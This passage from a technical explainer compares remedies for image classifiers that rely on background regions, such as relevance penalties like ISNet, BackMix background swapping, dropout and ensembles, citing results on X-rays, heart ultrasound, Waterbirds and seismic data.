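A penalty on background saliency only discourages what its saliency method detects, so a network can satisfy it and still rely on the background. The easiest way is to use the background to lower the other classes' scores. Suppose the animal in a picture gives "cat" and "dog" a score of 2 each, and a mark in the corner lowers the "dog" score by 3. The network then answers "cat" because of the mark, but a saliency map for the "cat" score shows nothing in the corner. ISNet makes a map for every class to prevent this.

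Combining the classes in one map can also hide the mark's influence, because its contributions to different classes can cancel. If the mark adds 2 to the "cat" score and takes 2 from the "dog" score, its total relevance is zero, although it has widened the gap between the scores by 4. The Dual ISNet therefore also penalises a second map that counts only positive contributions, which can't cancel. Counting only positive contributions is not enough by itself, since propagation rules that ignored negative evidence failed to make networks resistant to the background in preliminary experiments with the original ISNet.

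Gradient penalties can fail because the output can depend on a pixel whose gradient is zero, like pixel c in the first toy network. On the dog photographs, the network trained with RRR satisfied the penalty by shrinking its gradients instead of using the dogs, and it did almost as badly as the ordinary network when the number was removed.

GAIN worked on the dog photographs, but on the X-rays the network learned to produce Grad-CAM maps that didn't show its use of the background. Large receptive fields may be one way this happens, because a cell in the middle of a deep feature map can carry information from the edge of the image.

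Testing whether the penalty worked requires changing the region itself. Bassi and colleagues did this with their three test sets, and equal scores on all three are much better evidence than a dark background in a map. If the cue is unknown, an investigator can run the earlier swap test and record the change in every output, not just the winning class. If the map no longer highlights the region but the outputs change as much as before, the penalty has failed. A map from a method that the penalty did not use is a useful second check.

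For the seismic networks, the mask would be easy to make because the corner is the same in every image. But making a map for each of the 1,152 outputs would be slow. The Stochastic ISNet, another of the faster versions, makes a map for one randomly chosen class per training image, and the same approach could work with randomly chosen output pixels.

### Randomising the region's content

A second remedy is to make the region useless during training by swapping it between images. In the noise-cancelling model, let the output be x₁ − a·x₂, and suppose a fraction f of the training examples get x₂ from another example. The average squared error is then

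(1 − f) · v(1 − a)² + f · v(1 + a²)

which is smallest when a = 1 − f. The model therefore relies less on the second input as swaps become more common.

| Share of examples swapped | Weight on the corner (a) | Error variance if the corner still tracks the noise | Error variance if it no longer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2v |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.25v | 1.25v |
| All | 0 | v | v |

Swapping protects against change but loses the benefit the corner provided under the original conditions. A relevance penalty has the same drawback if the region was helping to cancel noise.

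Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) used swaps on heart ultrasound images in *BackMix*. Each image shows a wedge of tissue on a black background with only a few labels and measurements. The networks had to recognise the angle of view, which some of this text revealed. The researchers trained the networks on images from one medical centre, then tested them on new images from that centre and on images from 18 sites in 15 countries. They also measured the share of each Grad-CAM map that fell inside the wedge. The table gives averages over three training runs.

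| Training method | Accuracy, same centre | Accuracy, new sites | Share of map inside the wedge, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7% | 88.7% | 79.5% |
| Background made black | 96.2% | 89.8% | 80.8% |
| Background filled with noise | 95.5% | 89.3% | 81.9% |
| Background pixels shuffled | 96.6% | 89.9% | 82.1% |
| Background blurred | 97.2% | 87.9% | 78.8% |
| CutMix (mixes pairs of images and their labels) | 97.9% | 89.1% | 73.2% |
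| SMA (separates object and background features) | 97.2% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| BackMix | 96.9% | 92.4% | 85.6% |

BackMix did best at the new sites, though it did slightly worse than ordinary training at the original centre. Real backgrounds also worked better than black or noisy ones, probably because they kept the training images realistic.

Across the eight methods, the last column tracked accuracy at the new sites only moderately well, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. SMA moved the maps towards the tissue but lowered accuracy, while CutMix moved them away and slightly raised it. This comparison tests how much emphasis falls on a region, not which layer the emphasis begins in, and eight methods are too few for a firm conclusion.

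Swaps don't require a mask for every image. With masks for only 5 percent of the training set, BackMix reached 90.8 percent at the new sites, which was more than half of the full improvement. Giving the swapped images more weight in training raised this to 91.4 percent. The linear model would predict a much smaller effect from so few swaps. But unlike that model, the ultrasound network had a good alternative to the background, because the heart itself shows the angle of view.

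Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automated the procedure for photographs in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. A small network learns to separate objects from backgrounds, a second fills in the holes the objects leave, and the program then pastes the objects onto other backgrounds. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds, the first network needed rough outlines for only 287 images.

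In the hardest version of this test, every water bird in the training set appeared over water and every land bird over land. Ordinary training reached 33.4 percent accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 92.2 percent for the automated swaps. Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the combinations where the network performs worst, reached 27.6 percent because the training set contained none of the unusual combinations.

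This matters for scientific data, where such counterexamples may not exist. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also compares correction methods under scarce data and strong spurious correlations, conditions it describes as typical of safety-critical uses.

Roder and Schweighofer found that marking some background as part of the bird did little harm, but leaving parts of the bird in the background lowered accuracy sharply, presumably because the swapped backgrounds then still contained evidence about the bird. A mask should therefore include a margin around the bird, and the same should apply to the ridge in a dispersion image.

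Randomisation can also reduce accuracy where the background is useful. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than a network trained on the original photographs, but less accurate on the originals. They note that people also use context, especially when an object is blurred.

### Dropout, ensembles and changes to the architecture

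Input dropout needs no masks, but it gave mixed results on new data, as described earlier. It also hides pixels throughout the image, so it doesn't specifically train the network to ignore empty regions.

An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, can reduce the first kind of error calculated above, because networks trained from different starting weights may have different leftover weights on the noise. If those leftover weights are independent and average zero, combining five networks cuts the added variance from 0.25 to 0.05. But if all five have learned to subtract the same corner, the average subtracts it too, and the error variance in the second case is still 2v.

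*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* reports that ensembles partly reduce the problem, in that the pixels sufficient for a prediction contain more recognisable content. It warns that ensembling is no substitute for better training data. The result concerns which pixels are sufficient for a prediction, so it doesn't establish how an ensemble would respond if a corner of the image changed.

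Cohen and Gilmore changed the architecture of their networks by adding a fixed rule. They report that this moves saliency onto the object and substantially improves accuracy under types of pixel noise that weren't in the training data, but somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. However, the fully connected network in their digit experiments became more vulnerable to background noise, even though its saliency map looked cleaner.

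The evidence is weakest for using fewer layers or narrower filters. In the seismic study, removing layers reduced accuracy and narrower filters left the corners bright. Neither change was tested on out-of-distribution data. Among the photograph classifiers that Xiao and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones tended to depend less on the background. Those classifiers differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, but it gives no reason to expect a less accurate network to be more robust.

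### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise background relevance | Masks for the training images | F1 on X-rays from other hospitals rose from 0.55 to 0.77 | A poorly chosen penalty only cleans the map |
| Swap the region between images | Masks for at least some images | Accuracy on ultrasound images from new sites rose from 88.7% to 92.4% | Gives up any real help from the region |
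| Input dropout | A change to training | Better on corrupted images, worse on new photographs | Not aimed at the region |
| Ensemble | Several trained networks | More recognisable content in the pixels that suffice | Keeps any reliance that the networks share |
| Cohen and Gilmore's fixed rule | A modified network | Better accuracy under unfamiliar pixel noise | Can make the background matter more |
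| Fewer layers or narrower filters | A new design and retraining | Cleaner maps, but no test on out-of-distribution data | Fewer layers cost accuracy |

These results come from different tasks, so the sizes of the improvements aren't comparable. For the seismic networks, swapping corners is the natural remedy to try first because it needs only one fixed mask, keeps the five-layer design and doesn't depend on any saliency method being right. Comparing the old and new networks on simulations with different noise, sensor spacings and source positions would show whether relying on the corner hurts performance under those conditions. If the original network does just as well, there is little reason to give up the accuracy that the corner may provide.
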